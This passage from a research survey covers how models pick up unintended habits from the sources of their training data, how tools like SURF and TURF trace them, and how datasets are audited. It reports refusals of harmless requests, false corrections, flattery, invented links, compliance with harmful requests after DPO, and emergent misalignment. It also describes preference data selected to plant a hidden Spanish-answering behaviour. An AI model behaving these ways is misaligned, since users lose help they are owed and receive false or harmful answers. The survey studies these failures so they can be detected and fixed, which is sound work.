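Murray and colleagues tested this for two of the habits by editing prompts. They added LaTeX to maths problems from another dataset without changing the meaning. Tülu 3 then used sympy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it can't run Python and the results it invented were often wrong. The researchers also rewrote 1,500 logical-reasoning questions to look like data-extraction tasks. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B,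 a model from another developer, barely changed.

Only the format of the prompts changed, so these results show that format affects Tülu 3's behaviour. The claim that a particular dataset taught the habit is still an inference, but a good one, given how uneven the counts are and how little the new format affected Qwen2. For "elucidate", the only evidence is counts and example answers.

Some of Tülu 3's odd behaviour comes simply from bad training answers, which balancing the sources would not fix. One training prompt asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the answer is a short story about a boy called Alex. There are many more examples like it, and Tülu 3 learned to answer some simple questions with fiction about 8% of the time. Several other examples refuse to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and the model learned to refuse a range of harmless questions about that phone.

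### Retraining on altered data

The invention questions come from CoCoNot, a dataset of roughly 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. In one, the user asks when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer says that he didn't. Every training question in this form had a false premise, and Tülu 3 learned to wrongly deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

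Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of questions about false inventions and properly answered questions about true ones. Removing false examples made the models less likely to deny true inventions, and so did adding true examples. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so they kept the behaviour the data was meant to teach.

Only about 250 of CoCoNot's prompts have the invention format, but leaving out the rest of the dataset also lowered the rate of false denials. A developer who found only those 250 would have missed part of the cause.

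The phrase "I hope it is correct" gave an even clearer result. When Murray and colleagues deleted it from all the training answers, the trained model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When they deleted it from only some of the answers, the model sometimes used it, at a rate that depended on the mixture. The phrase is harmless but easy to count, and its use largely follows the formula.

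These retraining experiments are the best evidence in the study because they change the data and measure the effect on the model. They cover only fine-tuning, not the stages that follow it.

### Later training and larger models

After fine-tuning, Ai2 trained Tülu 3 with DPO and then with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model still invented Python output after this last stage, even though wrong answers earned no reward.

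Ai2 released a version of the model from each training stage, so Murray and colleagues could follow several habits from one stage to the next. They measured each habit as the difference between the model's answers to edited and original prompts. For example, Tülu 3 gives unusually short answers in Malay, so they translated simple English questions into Malay and compared how many short answers it gave in each language. The habits generally persisted through DPO and reinforcement learning, which strengthened some and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict.

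Ai2 trained versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same fine-tuning data. All three learned the habits, though the smallest was the most consistently affected.

Rewarding correct answers in one format during reinforcement learning needn't help in another, and can even widen the split between them. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a model that received identical questions under two formatting tags. Reinforcement learning on either tag drove performance on the other to zero. The researchers built this example deliberately, and it may not resemble ordinary training.

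Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when other exchanges came before the question, even if those exchanges were themselves denials. Murray and colleagues suggest that earlier exchanges make the prompt less like the training examples, which were short questions with nothing before them. The lack of context may therefore help trigger the denials, and tests that use bare prompts may overstate how often a deployed chatbot with a long system prompt makes this mistake.

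### Sentence structure as a cue

Instruction datasets often reuse a few sentence patterns. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to associate such a pattern with a subject. They used facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in or the genre of a book, and treated each kind of fact as a domain. Each domain had its own *syntactic template*, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. They kept the wording vague, stating only that one thing was associated with another, so that it wouldn't reveal the domain.

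They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from Ai2, on 21,606 of these examples. They then tested the models on facts written in their own domain's template and in another domain's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Wording | 1B, own template | 1B, other template | 7B, own template | 7B, other template | 13B, own template | 13B, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
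| As in training | 93 | 42 | 92 | 51 | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | 91 | 40 | 91 | 43 | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 | 41 | 90 | 49 | 93 | 56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 | 25 | 22 | 27 | 13 | 24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53 | 44 | 75 | 63 | 84 | 50 |

With the original wording, changing the template lowered performance by 41 to 54 percentage points, and larger models did no better. A model that had only memorised which names go together would have done equally well with either template. Shaib and colleagues created the link between template and domain themselves, so the drop is causal evidence that a model's use of a fact can come to depend on sentence structure.

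Replacing key words with their antonyms should change the answer or make the question meaningless, but the models gave the original answer about as often as before.

Still, grammar can't be the whole cue. Accuracy fell to between 13% and 24% when random words filled the same grammatical pattern, but a model that relied only on the sequence of parts of speech would have kept its high score. The models probably learned some mixture of sentence structure and particular words, either of which would serve as a source cue.

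Shaib and colleagues also looked for this effect in models trained on real instruction data. They used FlanV2, a collection that inserts examples of each task into a fixed set of templates. For one task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms. OLMo 2 scored 85% with templates classed as belonging to that task and 48% with the others. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

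This evidence is much weaker. The researchers couldn't see exactly which pairings of text and template each model had trained on, so they classed a template as belonging to the task if the model answered correctly with it. A template that worked once will probably work again after a small change in wording, whatever the training data contained, so some of the drop would appear in any model that handles some templates better than others.

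The samples also appear to be very small, since GPT-4o-mini's scores on this task are all values that eight or nine prompts would produce. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2.

### SURF, a search for misplaced behaviour

All these tests require a suspicion about which cue to try. Murray and colleagues built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) to find failures without one. It needs only the model's answers and a written description of the kind of failure to look for, such as wrongly telling users that they are mistaken. The search works as follows:

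1. Start with a large pool of *attributes*, short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took theirs from Tülu 3's training prompts.
2. Draw up to five attributes at random, and have a language model write a prompt that fits them all. Do this about 360 times.
3. Give the prompts to the model under test. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, where anything above 70 is an unambiguous failure.
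4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Give each attribute a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it.
5. Draw new attributes in proportion to these weights, and repeat for up to 20 rounds.

Suppose SURF has kept a short question about an invention, which scored 90, and a short question in Dutch, which scored 60. The weights are 150 for "short question", 90 for "about an invention" and 60 for "in Dutch", so SURF draws these attributes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time in the next round. The search therefore concentrates on attributes that the failures share. Different runs settle on different kinds of prompt, so Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 at once.

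They applied SURF to Tülu 3 and to leading commercial models of the time. The table shows what percentage of the 75 prompts from each search produced a failure:

| Model | Refusing harmless requests | False corrections | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
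| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF spends many rounds selecting prompts that make a model fail, so its scores don't measure failure rates in normal use. A score of 100 means that it found at least 75 such prompts, which could still be very rare among real users' requests. A low score may mean that the model is robust or that the search went badly.

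The failures were repeatable. In nine of the searches, Murray and colleagues took the 45 best prompts, wrote 20 variants of each and sampled 100 answers to every variant. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of per cent, and rewording the prompts lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models reduced failures considerably but did not eliminate them.

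The cue can be hard to identify even when the failure is easy to reproduce. Haiku wrongly answered "no" in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern. They also couldn't examine the commercial models' training data, so the claim that separate datasets caused these failures rests on analogy with Tülu 3.

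### TURF, from a bad answer to the training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) searches for the training examples that might have taught a model a given failure. To index the training data for this search, a language model writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training answer. An embedding model turns each attribute into a list of 4,096 numbers, with similar numbers for attributes that have similar meanings. TURF then sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters, which puts "informal tone" and "casual register" in the same group.

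Suppose a user asks a model to explain mergesort, a method of sorting lists, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model replies with a long answer full of code. TURF traces this in five steps:

1. A language model describes the bad answer with ten attributes, such as "provides code examples". It isn't told what was wrong with the answer, because otherwise it tends to write useless descriptions like "didn't follow instructions".
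2. A second language model, which does know the fault, picks the three attributes most responsible for it.
3. For each of these, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data. For "provides code examples", these come from training answers that contain code.
4. TURF looks up the prompts that led to those answers and counts how often each prompt cluster appears. Here "mentions a programming concept" gets 847 hits, "mentions Python" gets 312 and "is in Korean" gets 3.
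5. TURF assigns each attribute of the user's own prompt to its nearest cluster and picks the one with the most hits. The likely trigger is the mention of a programming concept.

The resulting explanation is that the model writes code when it sees a programming concept, even if the user has asked it not to. For prompts containing words like "elucidate", the trigger was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits. The cluster of questions about who made an AI model had only 212 hits, but these were nearly all of the 220 identity prompts in the data.

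A hit count can mislead because it doesn't account for how common a feature is overall. Of the 1,000 code answers retrieved, 831 followed formal prompts, but predicting when the model will write code requires the share of formal prompts that led to code. If 80% of all training prompts were formal, 831 would be little more than the 800 expected by chance. Dividing each count by the cluster's frequency in the whole dataset would help. The separate count of "elucidate", which found 85% of the word's uses in one coding dataset, partly addresses this problem.

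TURF finds correlations, which are a good source of hypotheses to test by retraining. It searches only the fine-tuning data, so it can't find behaviours that began in preference training.

### Tracing a change to preference pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, used the model's activations to trace one such behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, which nobody had planted. After DPO, if a harmful request included a harmless extra instruction, the model complied in certain cases where it had refused before.

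Let h(x, y) be the average activation of the model from before DPO as it reads prompt x and answer y. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts on which the model's behaviour had changed and averaged the difference between the new and old answers:

v = average of [h(x, y_after) − h(x, y_before)]

For each preference pair i in the training data, they calculated the same kind of difference between the chosen and rejected answers:

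uᵢ = h(xᵢ, chosen) − h(xᵢ, rejected)

They then ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between v and uᵢ. The cosine is close to 1 when a pair pushes the model in the direction it actually moved, and negative when the pair pushes the other way. In the highest-scoring pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive or harmful request and the rejected answer refused. The lowest-scoring pairs showed the reverse.

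To test whether this correlation is causal, Xiao and Aranguri changed the 378,000 preference pairs and repeated DPO from the same starting point. They then measured the share of harmful answers to 120 requests of the relevant kind from real users.

| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
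| Switch the chosen and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal, and slightly worse maths |
| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

These results are causal. The first two changes affected about 8% of the pairs and removed most of the behaviour. Ranking the pairs with a language model as judge, or with a method based on gradients, worked less well at this scale and cost at least ten times as much. (Both did better than the activation method when the researchers changed the fewest pairs.)

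Many of the top pairs seem to be mislabelled. For each prompt, several language models from a pool of 20 wrote answers, and GPT-4o scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. GPT-4o evidently gave compliant answers higher scores in many cases where a refusal was better. This kind of labelling error can occur whether or not the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources.

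The result of dropping four models looks more like a source effect, but it is hard to interpret. If all 20 models had contributed equally, removing every pair that involved any of the four would discard about 37% of the data, so the 84% isn't comparable with the 63%. Four ranking methods each picked a different set of four models, and the 84% comes from the most effective set. The four models may also just have complied with harmful requests more often. The experiment shows that pairs containing these models' answers caused much of the behaviour, but not that OLMo 2 had learned to recognise the models' style.

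Goodfire's later *Predictive Data Debugging* found a similar problem in Dolci, the preference data for OLMo 3. DPO on Dolci improved benchmark scores but made models more willing to answer harmful requests. The researchers traced this partly to pairs in which the chosen answer went along with a fictional setting and the rejected one refused. After they corrected the data, the model again refused a test request of this kind.

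Models trained on Dolci also learned some habits that appear only on certain topics. They offered many more web links in answers to sensitive questions, and nearly all the links were invented. They also praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics, although their overall level of flattery hardly changed, because an average over many topics can hide a habit learned from one small group of examples. The researchers' interventions did not completely remove either habit.

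Work like this depends on access to the data. Ai2 (2026) attributes Goodfire's results to its own release of the individual preference pairs, intermediate versions of the model and training recipes, which let the researchers change one component and measure the effect.

### Habits that spread beyond their dataset

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the Dolci researchers (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) checked their methods by altering the data for 5% of prompts so that the answers mentioned goblins. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, including responses on unrelated subjects. Four different corrections during DPO greatly reduced these mentions.

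The idea came from a case described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), in which the company's models began to use goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. One of the personalities ChatGPT offered, "Nerdy", produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the others.

OpenAI compared training outputs that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same tasks. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with those words. During training, mentions of the creatures increased in outputs produced with the Nerdy prompt, and by nearly the same proportion in outputs produced without it.

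In Tülu 3, a cue taken from one dataset triggered the behaviour that dataset taught. Here the behaviour appeared even without its cue. OpenAI thinks that training on the model's own outputs helped the behaviour spread, since the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The company dropped the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. The evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is strong, but it comes from comparing outputs, not from a controlled retraining experiment.

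### When removing the data does not help

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected to remove unwanted behaviours by finding and deleting the training examples that taught them. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples in several ways, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusal the one clear exception.

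Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained any variant of "your feelings are valid". Removing 10% of the data, chosen to target this habit, did not change the habit. Even deleting the bold markers from every training answer did not reduce the share of the model's answers with bold text.

The ranking methods were not useless, because they worked when a single source had taught the behaviour. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. Fine-tuning on the mixture caused *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

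| Ranking method | Risky-advice examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |
| Recorded source | 6,000 | 0.0% |

If developers had recorded where each example came from, they would not have needed a ranking method. The gradient method removed more of the risky advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so some examples must contribute more to misalignment than others.

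*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason for the poor result with gradients. Gradient-based methods, which estimate how much each training example affected a particular output, tend to pick examples that share words with the output instead of those that teach the behaviour. Kowal and colleagues got better results by measuring each example's effect on a direction in the model's activations that represents the behaviour. Simpler probe-based methods ran more than 20 times faster and often did about as well, but became less reliable when the training data differed greatly from the test prompts.

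Rosser and Lee favour the explanation that filtering failed for the other behaviours because OLMo 3 had already learned them. The model goes through mid-training before fine-tuning, and the mid-training data includes Tülu 3's. Fine-tuning may only have switched the model into the role of an assistant, with all the habits that come with it. Consistent with this, training only on coding problems, which have nothing to do with politics or feelings, brought out some degree of every behaviour except refusal.

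This would also explain why Murray and colleagues could eliminate "I hope it is correct". The phrase appeared only in their model's fine-tuning data, so deleting it there removed the source. Rosser and Lee's experiment was small, and their fine-tuned model gave a usable answer only about half the time, so a full-scale run might give different results.

Their other explanation is that the habits come from many examples that each contribute a little. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show that this can happen. They told a model, in a system prompt s, to answer in Spanish, and measured how much this instruction changed the probability of each answer r to a prompt p in an English dataset:

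Δ = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

They subtracted the rejected answer's Δ from the chosen answer's and kept the preference pairs with the largest differences. The original dataset contained no Spanish, but a second model trained on the selected pairs answered in Spanish. Each pair was only slightly correlated with the instruction, but the effects added up over many pairs.

Aden-Ali and colleagues selected their pairs to produce this effect, so it may be much weaker in data not selected this way. But when a behaviour does arise like this, TURF would find little, since it looks for training answers that visibly resemble the bad one.

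## Dataset audits that reveal the link between label and source

The easiest audits need only a record of where each example came from. Others need the examples themselves, and the most informative need a trained model's predictions. It makes sense to run them in that order, because the records determine which later tests are possible. For instance, if no source supplies both classes, nobody can measure how well a model separates the classes within a source.

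### Audits of records

An audit starts with a table of labels by source, like the one for the chatbot filter. The table should cover every recorded fact about an example's origin, because a single dataset can contain several sources. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) describes an audit of 128 time-series datasets that recorded, among other things, where each dataset's labels came from and who split it into training and test sets. Its categories allow for labels that only identify the device, season or person behind a recording, in which case the label is itself a source.

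Conditional entropy reduces the table to one number. It is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the source is known:

H(label | source) = −Σₛ P(s) Σ_y P(y | s) log₂ P(y | s)

With two equally common classes, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Complete nesting reduces it to 0, and a source unrelated to the label leaves it at 1. In the worked example from earlier, 1% of each class carried the other source's cue. If we read that cue as the source, each source has 99% of one class and 1% of the other, which gives

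−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits

The test score of a provenance-only baseline also measures the link between label and source. The simplest such baseline predicts the most common training label for each source, and it is right 99% of the time in the worked example.

The table below shows both measures for several datasets. The figures for the chatbot filter, the Qwen pairs and the X-rays follow from counts in earlier sections.

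| Dataset | Uncertainty left by the source | Balanced accuracy from source alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot filter, completely nested | 0 of 1 bit | 100% |
| Worked example | 0.08 of 1 bit | 99% |
| Mouse skulls, control or mutant | 0.41 of 1 bit | 87% |
| Qwen preference pairs relabelled by GPT-4o | 0.71 of 1 bit | 80.5% |
| Chest X-rays from two hospitals | 0.32 of 0.48 bits | 86% |

A strong link between label and source can look weak when measured by entropy. In the relabelled Qwen pairs, knowing which model wrote each answer removes only 29% of the uncertainty about which answer was chosen, yet it is enough to pick the chosen answer four times in five.

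Ordinary accuracy can hide the link between label and source. Most X-rays from each hospital show no pneumonia, so the best guess is "no pneumonia" wherever the image came from. That guess is right 90% of the time, and knowing the hospital doesn't improve its accuracy. Balanced accuracy and AUC avoid this problem.

#### Mouse skulls from 23 studies

Schuler and Schuler give the most complete example of an audit. They trained a neural network to distinguish mutant mice from ordinary ones, using three-dimensional skull scans that 23 studies had contributed to a public collection. On a test set of 422 scans, half from mutants and half from ordinary mice, the network's accuracy was 0.872. A classifier given only the study each scan came from scored 0.874.

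The study a sample came from is a strong clue to its label because 78% of the controls came from four surveys of natural variation between strains, which included no mutants. Some other studies supplied only mutants, and those that supplied both mutants and controls had about four mutants for every control.

A second network predicted the mutated gene from among 16 labels. Each label came from a single study, though two of the studies supplied several labels. Knowing the study alone removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label. A simple classifier using six recorded facts, including study, strain and sex, reached an accuracy of 0.720, compared with the network's 0.848.

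When a provenance-only baseline matches a model's score, that score is no evidence that the model has learned anything more than the source. The baseline still does not measure how much of the model's score comes from the source, because a network that correctly recognised mutant skulls 87% of the time would get the same score as one that recognised which study each skull came from.

#### File properties as a record

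Files sometimes contain unintended traces of their source. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) audited a popular collection of brain scans in which the healthy images came from a different source than most of the tumours. They trained a classifier on file size, image dimensions and compression settings, none of which show anatomy. It detected tumours with a balanced accuracy of 0.959, compared with 0.967 for ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 0.989 for the best of nine networks.

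The networks couldn't have used these file properties, because they received only the decoded images, resized to a standard grid. They could have used visible traces of the same processing, such as blurring from an earlier resize. As Vangala and colleagues point out, the baseline measures how much information the source provides but doesn't measure how a network would extract it.

They ran the same test on a collection of chest X-rays. File properties predicted the label with 0.992 balanced accuracy within the training images but only 0.496 on the official test images. A network could still have learned the shortcut from the training images, but the shortcut would not have raised its test score. Researchers should therefore score a baseline on the same test set as the model.

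Removing duplicates, a more common kind of audit, would not have revealed the link between source and label. The training set contained near copies of 460 of the 1,600 brain test images, but removing them left the link in place and hardly changed the networks' scores.

### Audits of content

Records cannot show whether the examples contain source cues, but a developer can test for them by training a classifier to predict the source, preferably *within one class*. A classifier trained on both classes of a nested dataset might predict the source by recognising harm, since harm also separates the sources. The 96.6% accuracy reported earlier for prompt datasets is ambiguous in this way, because the prompts included both attacks and benign requests. Recognising harm would not help a classifier tell one collection of harmless prompts from another.

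High accuracy on this test means that the sources are easy to recognise, but some of the differences between them may be substantive. For example, one collection of harmful prompts may be mostly about weapons and another about fraud. The test can't be run on a class with only one source, but a developer could collect a small batch of the same class from elsewhere for comparison.

#### Partial-input baselines

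A partial-input baseline is a classifier that receives only part of each example, and that part is chosen so that it shouldn't be enough to determine the label. In natural language inference, the classifier receives the second sentence without the first. For preference pairs, it might receive the answers without the prompt, or only measurements of the answers' style.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that in the maths section of RewardBench, an older test of reward models, the chosen answers put the final result in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones put it after the words "# Answer". A classifier could therefore pick the chosen answer from the box alone, without using the question or the maths.

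Style predicts the label less well in some other datasets. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual user's preferences. Classifiers that saw only the style of its answers reached at most 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models could still use style as a modest shortcut, so the researchers also had a language model reword every answer and found that the reward models' preferences persisted.

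An answer-only baseline may score high because it picks up real quality, since people can often tell that an answer rambles or contradicts itself without knowing the question. A high score is much more worrying if the baseline uses only formatting.

A low score doesn't rule out a link between label and source either. Suppose half the prompts come from a web forum and half from a set of exam questions on the same subjects. Model A wrote the chosen answers to the forum prompts and model B wrote the rejected ones, while the roles were reversed for the exam questions. Each model's answers are chosen half the time, so a table of labels by writer shows no link, and a classifier without access to the prompts can't predict which model's answer was chosen. But anyone who recognises both the kind of prompt and the writer can get every label right.

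In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built artificial datasets with hidden patterns of this sort and then found some in real data. They gave a model the second sentence of each inference example, plus some trivial patterns from the first. It solved 15% of the examples that researchers had considered hard because the second sentence alone was not enough. Source records can hide patterns in the same way, so a developer should also tabulate labels by combinations of sources, such as prompt collection and writer.

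#### Checking the audit itself

An audit may find nothing because it is insensitive. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted cues to see whether their audit would detect them. They were studying which jokes, stories, papers and other texts people prefer, and wanted to exclude features that predict popularity for irrelevant reasons, such as the time of posting. Their checks included scrambling the text to see whether a model could still predict the label, and looking through the most predictive short phrases.

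In one test, a footnote mark was added to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others. The audit caught all of the planted cues. This suggests that it can catch obvious marks, but a slight difference in vocabulary is much harder to notice than a footnote symbol.

#### Automated searches for cues

All of these baselines can reveal that a shortcut exists without saying what it is. UNMASK, the system built by Ravuru and Srivastava, searches for nameable cues in four steps:

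1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that answers true or false for any text, such as whether the text contains "never".
2. The system runs these programs on part of the data and keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a label, after correcting for the number of patterns tested.
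3. It repeats the test on a separate part of the data and drops any pattern whose association doesn't hold up.
4. If there is a trained classifier to test, another language model edits the pattern out of real examples while keeping their correct labels. The system counts the pattern as used if the edits significantly lower the probability that the classifier gives to the associated label.

On a natural language inference dataset, the search selected ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa used six. Neither model used the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it was one of the strongest patterns and multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten.

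In two datasets of film reviews, ordinary words of praise and blame strongly predicted the label, but none of the 13 testable patterns passed the editing step. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words are directly relevant to the task. The method may also have contributed, since an editor who removes "awful" from a review but has to keep it negative will leave or add other negative words, so the classifier's prediction should hardly change.

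The search also works on preference data. In the safety section of RewardBench 2, the odds of one label were 161 times as high for apologetic refusals. There was no reward model to test, so this is only a correlation. It is probably partly legitimate, because a refusal is often the right answer to a harmful request.

UNMASK can only find patterns that a short program can express, which excludes most differences in topic or tone. Searches that use a language model's internal features may find some of these differences. Bhalla and colleagues group such features by meaning. For each part of a preference dataset, they measure how much more active each group is in chosen answers than in rejected ones. A feature may be more active in chosen answers throughout the dataset just because those answers are longer, so they compare each part with the rest of the data. TURF, described earlier, instead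 starts from a model's bad answer and searches for training data that could explain it.

### Blind baselines in membership inference

Research on membership inference shows how much a field can overlook without these baselines. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. To test an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (*members*) and texts that weren't (*non-members*). For large language models, they often took the two from different sources.

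WikiMIA used Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after 2023 as non-members. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tried to separate the two groups without querying any language model. At a 5% false positive rate, looking for dates in the text identified 52.3% of the members, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which did query a language model, identified 43.2%.

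Das and colleagues used blind classifiers to beat the best published results on all eight datasets they examined. The margin was under one percentage point on three of them, but even a tie would have been damaging, since a blind classifier should do no better than guessing.

Careful matching did not fully solve the problem. One dataset contained scientific papers from February 2023 and March 2023, and a few words still gave a blind classifier a slight advantage. Papers from March were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4, which came out that month. Another dataset, LAION-MI, used image captions deliberately chosen to be hard to tell apart on average. The blind method still identified 8.9% of the members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 2.5% for the best attack, because some unusual captions were easy to classify.

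#### Evaluations since 2024

Later researchers have made a blind baseline part of the test's design. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, use the order in which a model reads its training data. They take a copy of the model saved partway through training, and count text from before that point as members and text from after it as non-members. Since the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups differ only by chance. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. So did most of the attacks, more or less, and none did significantly better than 0.5 on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. (They note that a far more expensive attack, which requires training many extra models, can succeed.)

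Cleaning the training and held-out data after they have been split is risky. Suppose a developer removes duplicates only from the training data. If two copies of a rare document both landed there, one would be removed, but if both landed in the held-out data, both would remain. Such documents would therefore be more common among the non-members. In earlier work that cleaned the two groups separately, blind classifiers reached AUCs of up to 0.86.

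*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) accepts a comparison only if its blind baseline falls within limits fixed before any scoring. Six comparisons failed, with blind AUCs of about 0.95, because their members and non-members came from different corpora. When both came from the same corpus, the blind AUC was between 0.48 and 0.54.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary, and got an average blind AUC of 0.50. The best attacks reached 0.68. When the researchers deliberately undid the matching, the attacks' AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, so a mismatch between sources can easily have a larger effect than the one the test is meant to measure.

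The gap between 0.68 and Wang and colleagues' results near 0.5 is partly due to differences in the data. The best attack that needed no labelled examples averaged 0.59 on text from pre-training and 0.78 on text from mid-training, which includes curated maths problems. Members and non-members may also be imperfectly matched. Shi and colleagues discarded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the training data. The remaining non-members may therefore contain fewer stock phrases, which would make them less predictable to a language model. A blind classifier that only counts words could miss this difference, but an attack based on predictability would score higher because of it.

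Randomising the label avoids the need for matching. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, suggest that a publisher add a random nine-digit number to each article. The publisher can later compare the probability a model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to all the others that could have been drawn. If the model was not trained on the article, the true number has at most a k in 1,000,000,000 chance of being among the k most probable, which is one in a million for the top thousand. The true number was drawn at random from the same set as the alternatives, so there is no difference in source to exploit.

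A blind AUC of 0.5 is the right target here because nothing in a text should reveal whether a model trained on it. But harmfulness is a property of the text, so a text-only baseline for a harm classifier should do better than chance, and the developer has to work out how much of its success comes from detecting harm rather than the source.

### Audits of predictions

The most direct way to test whether a trained model uses the source is to look at its scores within each source. Schuler and Schuler's network misclassified only 4% of the controls from the strain surveys as mutants (7 of 158). It misclassified 68% of the controls from studies that also supplied mutants (36 of 53), usually with more than 99% confidence.

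Across the nine studies with both classes in the test set, the AUC was 0.729. On all the other scans, where the study determines the label, it was 0.992. This is strong evidence that the network relied on something associated with the study, such as the strain of mouse. A network that had learned what mutations do to a skull would have been better at telling mutant mice from ordinary mice from the same laboratories.

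Schuler and Schuler combine six checks, none of them new on its own, into an audit for pooled datasets:

| Check | Result for the mouse skulls | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Table of labels by source | The study leaves 0.41 of 1 bit of uncertainty about control or mutant | Whether the network uses the source |
| Provenance-only baseline | 0.874, compared with 0.872 for the network | How much of the network's score comes from the source |
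| Scores within a source | AUC from 0.59 to 0.85 in the three studies with more than five test controls | Whether the remaining success comes from the mutation or from another difference, such as age or scanner |
| Probability given to labels from the example's own source | 98.8% on average for the gene network | That the network recognises the source, because one that recognised the gene would do the same |
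| Where the errors fall | 18 of 20 errors named another gene from the same study and strain, where about 2 would be expected by chance | Whether those errors come from skull shape or from the source |
| Agreement between validation and test sets | Some apparent confusions between genes ran in opposite directions in the two sets | Whether a pattern would appear in data from new sources |

The check on errors matters because a network that only recognised studies would also confuse related conditions, since researchers tend to study these together. Six of the gene network's 20 errors confused members of one gene family. These errors might suggest that it had learned some biology, but a single study had bred all three of those mutants to compare them.

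#### The matched cohort

To see what remained without the shortcut, Schuler and Schuler built a smaller dataset of 924 skulls from seven studies. It had equal numbers of controls and mutants, balanced by sex, within every combination of study, strain and life stage. A classifier that used only these recorded facts did no better than chance.

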